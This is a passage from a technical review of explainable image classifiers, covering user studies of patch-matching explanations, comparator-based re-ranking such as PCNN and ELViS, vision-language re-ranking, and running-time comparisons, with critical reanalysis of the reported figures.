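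Reweighting also reversed a result in the 2021 experiment. The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reweights the experiment's results to match the real mix of easy, hard, correct and wrong predictions. On unaltered dog photographs, people who saw neighbors had scored slightly lower than people who saw only the confidence (56.73% against 58.33%). After reweighting, those who saw neighbors scored higher (82.88% against 76.45%). Neighbors made people accept more predictions, which hurts accuracy when half the labels are wrong but helps when most are right.

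### Why boxes make people more cautious

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra rejections. The re-ranked neighbors are more varied than kNN's, so they give the user more evidence against a wrong label. And some boxes fall on background, which makes the match look doubtful.

The groups without boxes help separate these effects. Users caught 33.2% of wrong bird predictions with kNN, 38.8% with CHM-Corr's neighbors alone, and 53.5% with the boxes added, so nearly three quarters of the difference came with the boxes. Nguyen and colleagues did measure greater variety in the re-ranked neighbors, but only for pictures on which every kNN user had been wrong and every CHM-Corr user right, a selection that favors their explanation.

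Users may also reject more predictions because an explanation looks bad, whether or not it is faithful. In the 2021 experiment, one group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. On dogs, this group caught 46.2% of the wrong predictions, more than any other group, compared with 33.0% for people who saw neighbors. But it also accepted the fewest correct ones, and its d′ was 0.46, practically the same as the 0.47 for people who saw no heatmap. The appendix attributes the extra rejections to the heatmaps' poor quality.

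Boxes placed at random might make people just as cautious as matched boxes do. The 2022 experiment had no group that saw random boxes, so it didn't test this.

The boxes also seem to help least with the most similar species. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the same five pairs of species led to the most wrong acceptances in the CHM-Corr groups with and without boxes.

| Correct species, and the label users accepted | Wrong acceptances with boxes | Wrong acceptances without boxes |
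|---|---|---|
| Great grey shrike, loggerhead shrike | 20 | 19 |
| Horned grebe, eared grebe | 15 | 9 |
| California gull, western gull | 15 | 15 |
| Louisiana waterthrush, northern waterthrush | 13 | 12 |
| Le Conte's sparrow, Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 13 | 15 |

The totals are 76 with boxes and 70 without, although people with boxes made about a quarter fewer mistakes of this kind overall. These numbers are only suggestive, because lists of the worst cases exaggerate the difficulty of their entries. But a layperson can't tell which shrike it is from boxes that connect one shrike's head to another's.

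### People and classifiers as a team

The 2022 paper also claims that people and classifiers together are more accurate than either alone. No such teams actually worked together in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues combined the answers they already had, letting the classifier decide when its confidence reached a threshold and using people's answers for the rest:

team accuracy = X × accuracy of classifier + (1 − X) × accuracy of people

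where X is the share of pictures that the classifier handles. For comparison, the classifier alone accepts its own label when its confidence reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds, classifier alone | Birds, team | ImageNet-ReaL, classifier alone | ImageNet-ReaL, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 87.38 | 87.45 | 86.11 | 88.63 |
| kNN | 87.40 | 86.66 | 85.95 | 87.24 |
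| EMD-Corr | 86.88 | 86.86 | 85.91 | 88.02 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.48 | 86.25 | 85.36 | 87.89 |

Matched patches gave people no clear advantage in judging predictions. On birds, adding people raised accuracy by 0.77 points for CHM-Corr and lowered it by 0.02 points for EMD-Corr. On both collections, the team without explanations did best. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of explanations average out in this arrangement.

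The comparison with people alone is also unequal. The team figures apply to the natural mix of predictions, but the figures for people come from the experiment, where half the predictions were wrong. "People alone" had also seen the classifier's label and confidence. If the scores are reweighted to the natural mix, ResNet-50 users who judged every ImageNet picture would score about 88.5%, almost the same as the team's 88.63%. The team's advantage on ImageNet is that people need to look at only 11.5% of the pictures. On birds, the team would do better than ResNet-50 users who judged every picture (87.45% against about 83%).

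A second problem with the comparison to the classifier is that the method can show a gain even when the team and the classifier make identical decisions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the experiment included 455 answers about low-confidence predictions, and 84.62% were right. The label was wrong in 408 of these cases (90%), compared with only about 63% of all low-confidence predictions in the collection. A person who rejected every one of these labels would have scored 89.7% in the experiment, and the formula would give the team 89.2%. The classifier alone also rejects all of them but scores only about 86.2%, three points lower.

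Some of the reported gain of 2.52 points is probably real. With the correct mix, the team's accuracy would be between about 86% and 89%, depending on how people answered in the 47 cases where the label was right. The team would beat the classifier if people accepted more than about one in eight of those labels, which seems likely. The bird results have the same problem and much smaller gains, so they are weak evidence that people improve on the classifier.

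Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had already found signs of such a benefit in 2021, reporting 84.79% accuracy on ImageNet for people who saw only the label and confidence, compared with 80.79% for the network alone.

### Letting people choose the patches

Perhaps boxes didn't improve judgment because users could only look at them. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHM-Corr++, which lets the user choose the patches that CHM-Corr compares, then shows a new prediction and new matches. In one example, CHM-Corr labels a cardinal as a summer tanager when it uses patches of the body, but labels it correctly when the user adds the beak.

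Eighteen machine learning experts, mostly graduate students, made 1,400 decisions about birds. Those with the ordinary CHM-Corr display were right 72.68% of the time, and those with the interactive version, which let them choose patches, were right 73.57% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. People with the interactive version accepted slightly more of the correct predictions (86.79% against 85.21%) and rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (59.39% against 60.13%).

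Users tried about two selections of patches per picture and seem to have taken an unchanged label as a sign that it was right.

| Original label | What happened when the user chose patches | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Label stayed the same | 90.80 |
| Correct | Label became wrong | 75.21 |
| Wrong | Label stayed the same | 52.55 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11 |
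| Wrong | Changed to the correct label | 65.43 |

A label that stays the same is weak evidence, because the shortlist may determine the vote whichever patches the user picks. Even when the program found the correct species, people accepted the original wrong label about a third of the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds in these photographs are large and centered, so CHM-Corr's own patches are usually good enough. Cluttered scenes might give users more to correct. With only 18 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

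### Convincing matches for wrong labels

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested Keypoint Counting Classifiers, which show matches, against PIP-Net, which shows boxes around learned parts, and KMEx, which shows a heatmap. The 51 participants knew a fair amount about AI and little about birds. Each person judged three predictions from each method without seeing the species names, and rated how well they agreed with what the method showed on a scale from 1 to 4.

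| | Keypoint counting | KMEx | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (%) | 88.16 | 85.71 | 77.92 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (%) | 35.06 | 35.53 | 46.05 |
| Quality rating, correct predictions | 3.34 | 2.84 | 3.06 |
| Quality rating, wrong predictions | 3.10 | 2.50 | 2.70 |

People gave the keypoint matches the highest ratings but caught only 35% of the wrong predictions. The matches looked nearly as good for wrong labels (3.10) as for right ones (3.34), which may be because body parts match across species. Wickstrøm and colleagues link the high ratings to people's trust in wrong predictions.

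PIP-Net's users caught more mistakes, but the difference was not significant, and each percentage comes from only about 75 answers. The d′ values (0.80, 0.70 and 0.67, in the order of the table) are too close to rank the methods. When people disagreed with a prediction, they felt more confident with keypoints than with the other displays. Wickstrøm and colleagues see this as a step toward correcting the model, but greater confidence does not show that people were right to disagree.

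Their questionnaire follows HIVE. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's design, arguing that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people differ too much in how they score vague qualities. It also objects that HIVE sorts the learned parts by category and hides their scores, so participants don't see the process the model follows. The first objection applies to the quality ratings here, but much less to the count of mistakes caught.

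Newer work still relies on ratings of appearance. *ProDG* (2026), which explains a classifier with generated example images, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how closely the generated images resembled the input. Participants also chose which of two explanations fitted a picture better, one based on the categories the model responded to most strongly and one on random categories. Both tasks test whether an explanation is plausible. A convincing explanation of a wrong label would also do well, so the tasks can't show whether people would catch the mistake.

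### Showing the alternatives

*PCNN* tested whether people judge bird labels better when they also see other likely species. One group of 33 laypeople saw five neighbors from the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw one neighbor from each of the five most probable species, as ranked by the classifier and its trained comparator. Neither display marked any patches.

| | Predicted species only | Five probable species |
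|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (%) | 54.55 | 64.58 |
| Correct predictions accepted (%) | 90.99 | 79.78 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (%) | 22.28 | 49.31 |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The gain of ten points is slightly too large because the first group happened to see more wrong predictions than correct ones (525 against 465), and it judged the wrong ones less accurately. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would have been 56.6% and the gain about eight points.

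Part of that gain comes from people rejecting more predictions, as with the boxes. But d′ also rose, from 0.58 to 0.82, which did not happen with the boxes. The increase is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is promising but not established.

People would still score higher by accepting every prediction than by judging each one, because the classifier in this experiment was right 88.59% of the time. At that rate, people who saw only the predicted species would score about 83%, and people who saw the alternatives about 76%.

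The paper also overstates how badly people do with neighbors from a single species. In the 2022 experiment, kNN users accepted 66.8% of wrong bird predictions. The paper reports this rate as 81.5%, which is the share of all predictions they accepted, including correct ones.

Choosing neighbors differently can also help people doubt wrong predictions without making them more suspicious of correct ones. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people rated how likely each prediction was to be correct. Wrong predictions got an average rating of 2.83 with ordinary nearest neighbors and 2.49 with neighbors selected by their features, a significant improvement. Ratings of correct predictions hardly changed (4.35 and 4.33).

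No experiment appears to have combined matched boxes with rival species. Such an experiment would need four groups that see boxes, rivals, both, or neither, all judging the same predictions from the same classifier. Most of those predictions should be right, as they are in ordinary use. A fifth group that sees randomly placed boxes would show whether the location of the boxes matters.

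## Explicit matching compared with a learned comparison

The rival species in the *PCNN* display come from a system that also uses them to correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues attach their trained comparator to a finished classifier, which they leave unchanged:

1. The classifier gives every category a confidence, and the program keeps the ten highest.
2. For each of the ten, the program finds the training image whose pooled embedding is nearest to the query's.
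3. The comparator takes the query and that image and outputs a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely they are to belong to the same category.
4. The program multiplies each score by the classifier's confidence in that category, and outputs the category with the highest product.

One of their examples is a photograph of an otterhound that the classifier labels "Irish terrier". Multiplying by the comparator's scores reverses the order of the two breeds:

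| Breed | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish terrier | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Otterhound | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

If c is the confidence and s the score, category B overtakes category A when

s_B / s_A > c_A / c_B

For the otterhound, the left side is 5.3 and the right side is 2.4. The scores are often close to 0 or 1, so they can change the top prediction even when the classifier is confident. In another example, the classifier gave an Aston Martin 89% and the correct Ferrari 5%. To rank first, the Ferrari needed a score about 18 times as high as the Aston Martin's. The Ferrari scored 0.99 and the Aston Martin 0.00, after rounding.

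### How the comparator learns

The comparator starts from the same 49 patch embeddings per image that EMD-Corr uses. It adds a summary token to each image. Self-attention layers mix information within each image, and cross-attention layers pass information between the two. A small four-layer network then turns the two summary tokens into the score s. Training minimizes the usual loss for yes-or-no questions,

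−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

where y is 1 if the two photographs show the same category and 0 if they don't.

The choice of training pairs strongly affects accuracy. For each of the 5,994 bird training photographs, Nguyen and colleagues took the ten nearest photographs of the same species, plus the nearest photograph from each of the nine other species that the classifier considered most probable. This gave 113,886 pairs. The different-species pairs are called hard negatives because the birds look alike. When the wrong species were picked at random instead, the system reached 86.55% accuracy on birds, only 0.72 points above the classifier alone. With hard negatives it reached 88.59%, so they account for about three quarters of the gain over the classifier.

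### Accuracy on birds, cars and dogs

The systems in this table all use a ResNet-50. The bird versions start from the network trained on iNaturalist.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds (CUB-200) | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, cosine distance | 85.46 | 87.48 | 85.56 |
| EMD-Corr | 84.98 | 87.40 | 85.57 |
| CHM-Corr | 83.27 | 85.03 | 85.59 |
| kNN, comparator's score as the distance | 86.88 | 88.90 | 82.33 |
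| Classifier alone | 85.83 | 89.73 | 85.82 |
| Classifier × comparator | 88.59 | 91.06 | 86.31 |

The comparator improved the classifier on all three collections, by 2.76, 1.33 and 0.49 points. Three training runs on birds gave between 88.42% and 88.82%, so the gain there doesn't depend on a lucky run. Patch matching never improved on kNN by more than 0.03 points.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their system leads the two patch-matching classifiers by around four points on birds and cars and 0.7 on dogs. Some of that lead comes from the ordinary classifier they started with, which was already more accurate than EMD-Corr. That difference accounts for 2.33 of the 3.66 points between EMD-Corr and the full system on cars, but only 0.85 of 3.61 on birds.

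Using the comparator inside kNN removes this advantage. The comparator then beats EMD-Corr by 1.90 points on birds and 1.50 on cars, but loses by 3.24 on dogs. It also did badly on dogs when it reordered the ten breeds without the classifier's confidence, lowering accuracy from 85.82% to 83.39%. The confidence evidently carries information that the comparator lacks.

### Where the gain comes from

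Nguyen and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the query with the ten bird photographs. In each case, the program chose the species with the best match and did not use the classifier's confidence.

| Method of comparison | Accuracy on birds (%) |
|---|---|
| Earth Mover's Distance over 49 patches | 54.83 |
| Cosine distance | 60.20 |
| Small network trained on pairs, embeddings fixed | 83.76 |
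| Small network trained on pairs, embeddings retrained | 87.31 |
| Full comparator, with attention layers | 87.72 |

The first two figures are very low, but this test is hard on fixed formulas. It uses only one photograph per species, so there is no vote to average out a misleading match. With the same bird embeddings, both formulas reach about 85% when 20 neighbors vote. The result shows that a trained comparator handles single examples much better, but not that the Earth Mover's Distance is useless for birds.

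In the lower rows, retraining the embeddings added 3.55 points, while the attention layers, which let the network compare the two images in detail, added only 0.41, or about 24 photographs. The paper's main text credits the 3.55 points to the attention layers, but its appendix shows that they came from retraining. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from embeddings that separate similar species, not from comparing two images in detail.

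EMD-Corr's bird embeddings were trained on iNaturalist and not on CUB-200, whereas the comparator's were trained further on CUB-200. This difference complicates the comparison between the two methods. Running EMD-Corr on the comparator's retrained embeddings would show how much of the gap is due to the matching method, but neither paper includes that test.

The same caution applies to the largest gains. When Nguyen and colleagues attached the bird comparator to a weaker classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 60.22% to 83.60%. The comparator contains a stronger network trained on wildlife, and its scores alone gave 84.38%. With a classifier that already scored 87.04%, multiplying by the comparator's scores added 0.10 points.

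### What the score no longer shows

The otterhound's score of 0.85 can't be divided among pairs of patches the way an EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr score can, because it comes from several layers in which every patch can affect every other, followed by a network that processes the two summaries together. A heatmap or a display like PAIR-X could suggest which regions mattered, but only as a separate explanation produced afterward.

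The user can still follow the last step, because a table of ten photographs with their confidences and scores shows exactly why the otterhound moved ahead of the terrier. It doesn't show why the two otterhounds scored 0.85. The scores also give little warning of a mistake. The comparator's average confidence was 99% when it accepted a correct top bird label from the classifier, and 92% when it accepted a wrong one.

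The system is also harder to extend than a kNN classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added labeled images from 64 new categories to a kNN classifier with fixed DINOv2 embeddings. It got about 87% of the new test images right, and its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. In *PCNN*, the first classifier can only propose categories it was trained on, so adding a new bird species requires retraining that classifier.

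### Learning from patterns of similarity

ELViS, the 2026 model by Suma and colleagues, lies between the two approaches. It learns how to turn patch similarities into a score, but keeps the matches explicit. Its purpose is to retrieve other images of the same object, such as a particular building or painting, and not to classify images by category. It compares two images as follows:

1. It keeps the 600 patch embeddings in each image that a separate detector rates as most informative, and shortens each to 128 numbers.
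2. It computes the similarity Sᵢⱼ of every patch i in one image to every patch j in the other, 360,000 values in all.
3. It refines these values by optimal transport, with an extra "dustbin" in each image for patches that have no good match.
4. It keeps the strongest match for each patch, converts it to a vote between 0 and 1, and adds up the votes.

If Pᵢⱼ is the flow between two patches, the final score is

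score = Σᵢ f(maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ f(maxᵢ Pᵢⱼ)

where f is a small learned function. Because f receives only the strength of a match, it can't learn that towers or picture frames are important. Two other parts do depend on appearance: the step that shortens the embeddings, and a small network that decides how readily each patch goes to the dustbin.

Without the dustbin, the average result on unfamiliar kinds of image fell from 55.0 to 32.8, below the 38.9 for no re-ranking. EMD-Corr has no dustbin and relies on its patch weights to limit the influence of the background.

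These results are in mean average precision, which is 100 if every image of the right object ranks above all the others. The table compares ELViS with three other trained models, all transformers. RRT and AMES process the embeddings of both images, much like the comparator in *PCNN*, while R²Former processes similarities. "Transport only" uses a dustbin with a fixed setting and adds up the strongest matches without a trained comparison. All methods re-rank 400 candidates using DINOv2 patch embeddings.

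| Mean average precision | Trained on landmarks: landmarks | Trained on landmarks: other images | Trained on household items: household items | Trained on household items: other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | 42.5 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Transport only | 42.2 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| RRT | 51.1 | 48.6 | 57.1 | 34.2 |
| R²Former | 50.6 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 42.8 |
| AMES | 52.4 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 41.4 |
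| ELViS | 50.5 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

The transformers that process embeddings did best on the kind of image they had trained on. On other kinds, transport without a trained comparison beat them, and ELViS did best. RRT trained on household items gave worse results on other images than no re-ranking did. Nguyen and colleagues tested the bird comparator only on ordinary photographs of the categories it had learned, so it too might lose its advantage on other kinds of images, such as drawings or damaged pictures.

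However, transport alone doesn't always help. With DINOv3 embeddings and landmark training, it scored 51.4 on other images, compared with 60.5 for no re-ranking and 67.4 for ELViS. Comparing grids of DINO features also brought no improvement in Kargın's statue experiment. The newer embeddings seem to need learned adjustment before their patch similarities are useful for re-ranking.

Suma and colleagues also tested a more extreme shift, matching photographs that astronauts took by hand to satellite images of the same place. For the Alps, the top result was right for 35.7% of queries without re-ranking, 44.0% with AMES and 55.1% with ELViS. Both re-rankers improved results on this unfamiliar kind of image, but a system trained specifically for the task reached 98.1%.

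ELViS preserves more of the explanation than the bird comparator does. Its score is a sum of 1,200 votes, each for a pair of patches that a program can draw. Suma and colleagues draw only the 25 strongest, and they didn't test whether the pictures help people.

The votes also don't account for how the patches are arranged, which can cause false matches when an object has many repeated parts, such as windows. *Topological RANSAC for instance verification and retrieval without fine-tuning* (An, Seon and colleagues, 2023) shows a standard matcher finding 22 consistent points between two different buildings and only 18 between two photographs of the same one. The paper adds a rule, which needs no training, that patches that overlap in one image must have partners that overlap in the other. On the harder queries of a benchmark of Oxford buildings, this raised mean average precision from 42.0 to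 46.9. Better rules can therefore still improve explicit matching, at least for rigid objects.

### Vision-language models as re-rankers

A vision-language model can take the whole shortlist at once, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The neighbors improved its performance on both ordinary and shifted photographs.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-ReaL |
|---|---|---|
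| Gemini 1.5 Flash, query only | 69.6 | not reported |
| DINOv2, kNN | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| DINOv2, linear classifier | 86.3 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with 50 neighbors | 88.5 | 89.9 |

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the neighbors contribute most of the performance, since Gemini scored 19 points lower without them. But the neighbors supply both pictures to compare and a short list of category names to choose from. Without that list, Gemini can describe a picture correctly and still miss the exact name that ImageNet uses. The results on ImageNet-ReaL, which accepts several labels for many pictures, suggest that the exact name matters. Gemini's lead over kNN shrinks from 5.0 points to 2.8 on that benchmark, and its lead over the linear classifier shrinks from 2.2 to 0.4. Giving Gemini the 50 labels without the neighbors' images would separate the two effects.

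The user learns much less about the reasons for an answer than with patch matching. They can see the 50 neighbors but not which ones influenced the answer, and Gemini can name a category that none of them has. In an ordinary vote, each neighbor's contribution is a known number. Geirhos and colleagues used those numbers to find training images that often contributed to mistakes, and giving these images less weight raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. With Gemini, the only way to measure a neighbor's influence is to remove it and ask again. The user would need to run the same kind of check on any reasons Gemini gave.

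Gemini 1.5 Flash is a 2024 model, and vision-language models have improved greatly since, so 88.5% probably understates what this approach can do now. *Zero-shot Vision-Language Reranking for Cross-View Geolocalization* (2026) compares ways of prompting a model to re-rank candidates when working out where a photograph was taken. It describes re-ranking images this way as less explored than re-ranking text. Work on text has used three methods, which for a shortlist of 50 would take 50 requests to score each candidate separately, up to 1,225 to choose between two candidates at a time, or one long request to order the whole list. Separate scores would be the easiest for a user to inspect, because each would belong to one training image, but they still wouldn't come from listed patches.

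### Running time

Both papers by Nguyen and colleagues report times for 1,000 queries on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, except for the indexed search, which ran on a CPU.

| Seconds for 1,000 queries | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 9 |
| kNN with a search index | 17 | 10 |
| kNN without an index | 1,112 | 24 |
| EMD-Corr, re-ranking step | 2,219 | 1,928 |
| CHM-Corr, re-ranking step | 10,643 | 6,921 |
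| Classifier × comparator | not reported | 65 |
| The same, skipping species below 1% confidence | not reported | 29 |

On birds, the comparator system is about 30 times as fast as EMD-Corr. It compares 10 pairs of images per query instead of 50, and each comparison takes about 5 milliseconds instead of 39. Skipping the improbable species cuts comparisons to about 2.5 per query and lowers accuracy by only 0.08 points. These times don't include training the comparator, which took 100 passes through the 113,886 pairs.

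Optimal transport does not have to be as slow as it is in EMD-Corr. On ImageNet, EMD-Corr takes about 44 milliseconds to compare a pair of images with 49 patches each. ELViS takes about 0.1 milliseconds with 600 patches each. These times come from different setups, and ELViS's assumes that the database embeddings are already stored, but a gap of more than 400 times suggests that EMD-Corr could be made much faster.

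Caching the patch embeddings of the training images could save time. Without a cache, a program has to run all 50 candidates through ResNet-50 for every query, which takes roughly 50 × 9 = 450 seconds per 1,000 queries, about a fifth of EMD-Corr's total time. The pooled embeddings that Nguyen and colleagues stored for ImageNet take up 9.8 gigabytes. Storing 49 patch embeddings per image would take about 480 gigabytes, or about 30 if each were shortened to 128 numbers, as in ELViS. It is unknown how this shortening would affect EMD-Corr's accuracy.

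Solving many transport problems together could save more time. The 50 problems for a query are independent and equal in size, which suits a graphics processor, and ELViS's time was measured on batches of 500 pairs. ELViS also runs only 10 Sinkhorn rounds, while EMD-Corr runs 100. When Suma and colleagues trained a version of ELViS with a single round, its score on unfamiliar images fell only from 55.0 to 53.4. EMD-Corr might lose more accuracy with fewer rounds, because its embeddings were not trained with unfinished solutions.

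CHM-Corr would benefit less from caching. A program can store the embeddings of each training image, but it has to compute the correlation tensor and run the voting for every pair, because they depend on both images.

Both re-rankers could also skip queries whose label would stay the same under any reordering. In the 2022 data, all 20 nearest neighbors shared a label for about 37% of the ImageNet photographs, and many of these photographs could probably skip re-ranking. The program could label those as fast as kNN and match patches only if someone asked to see the boxes.
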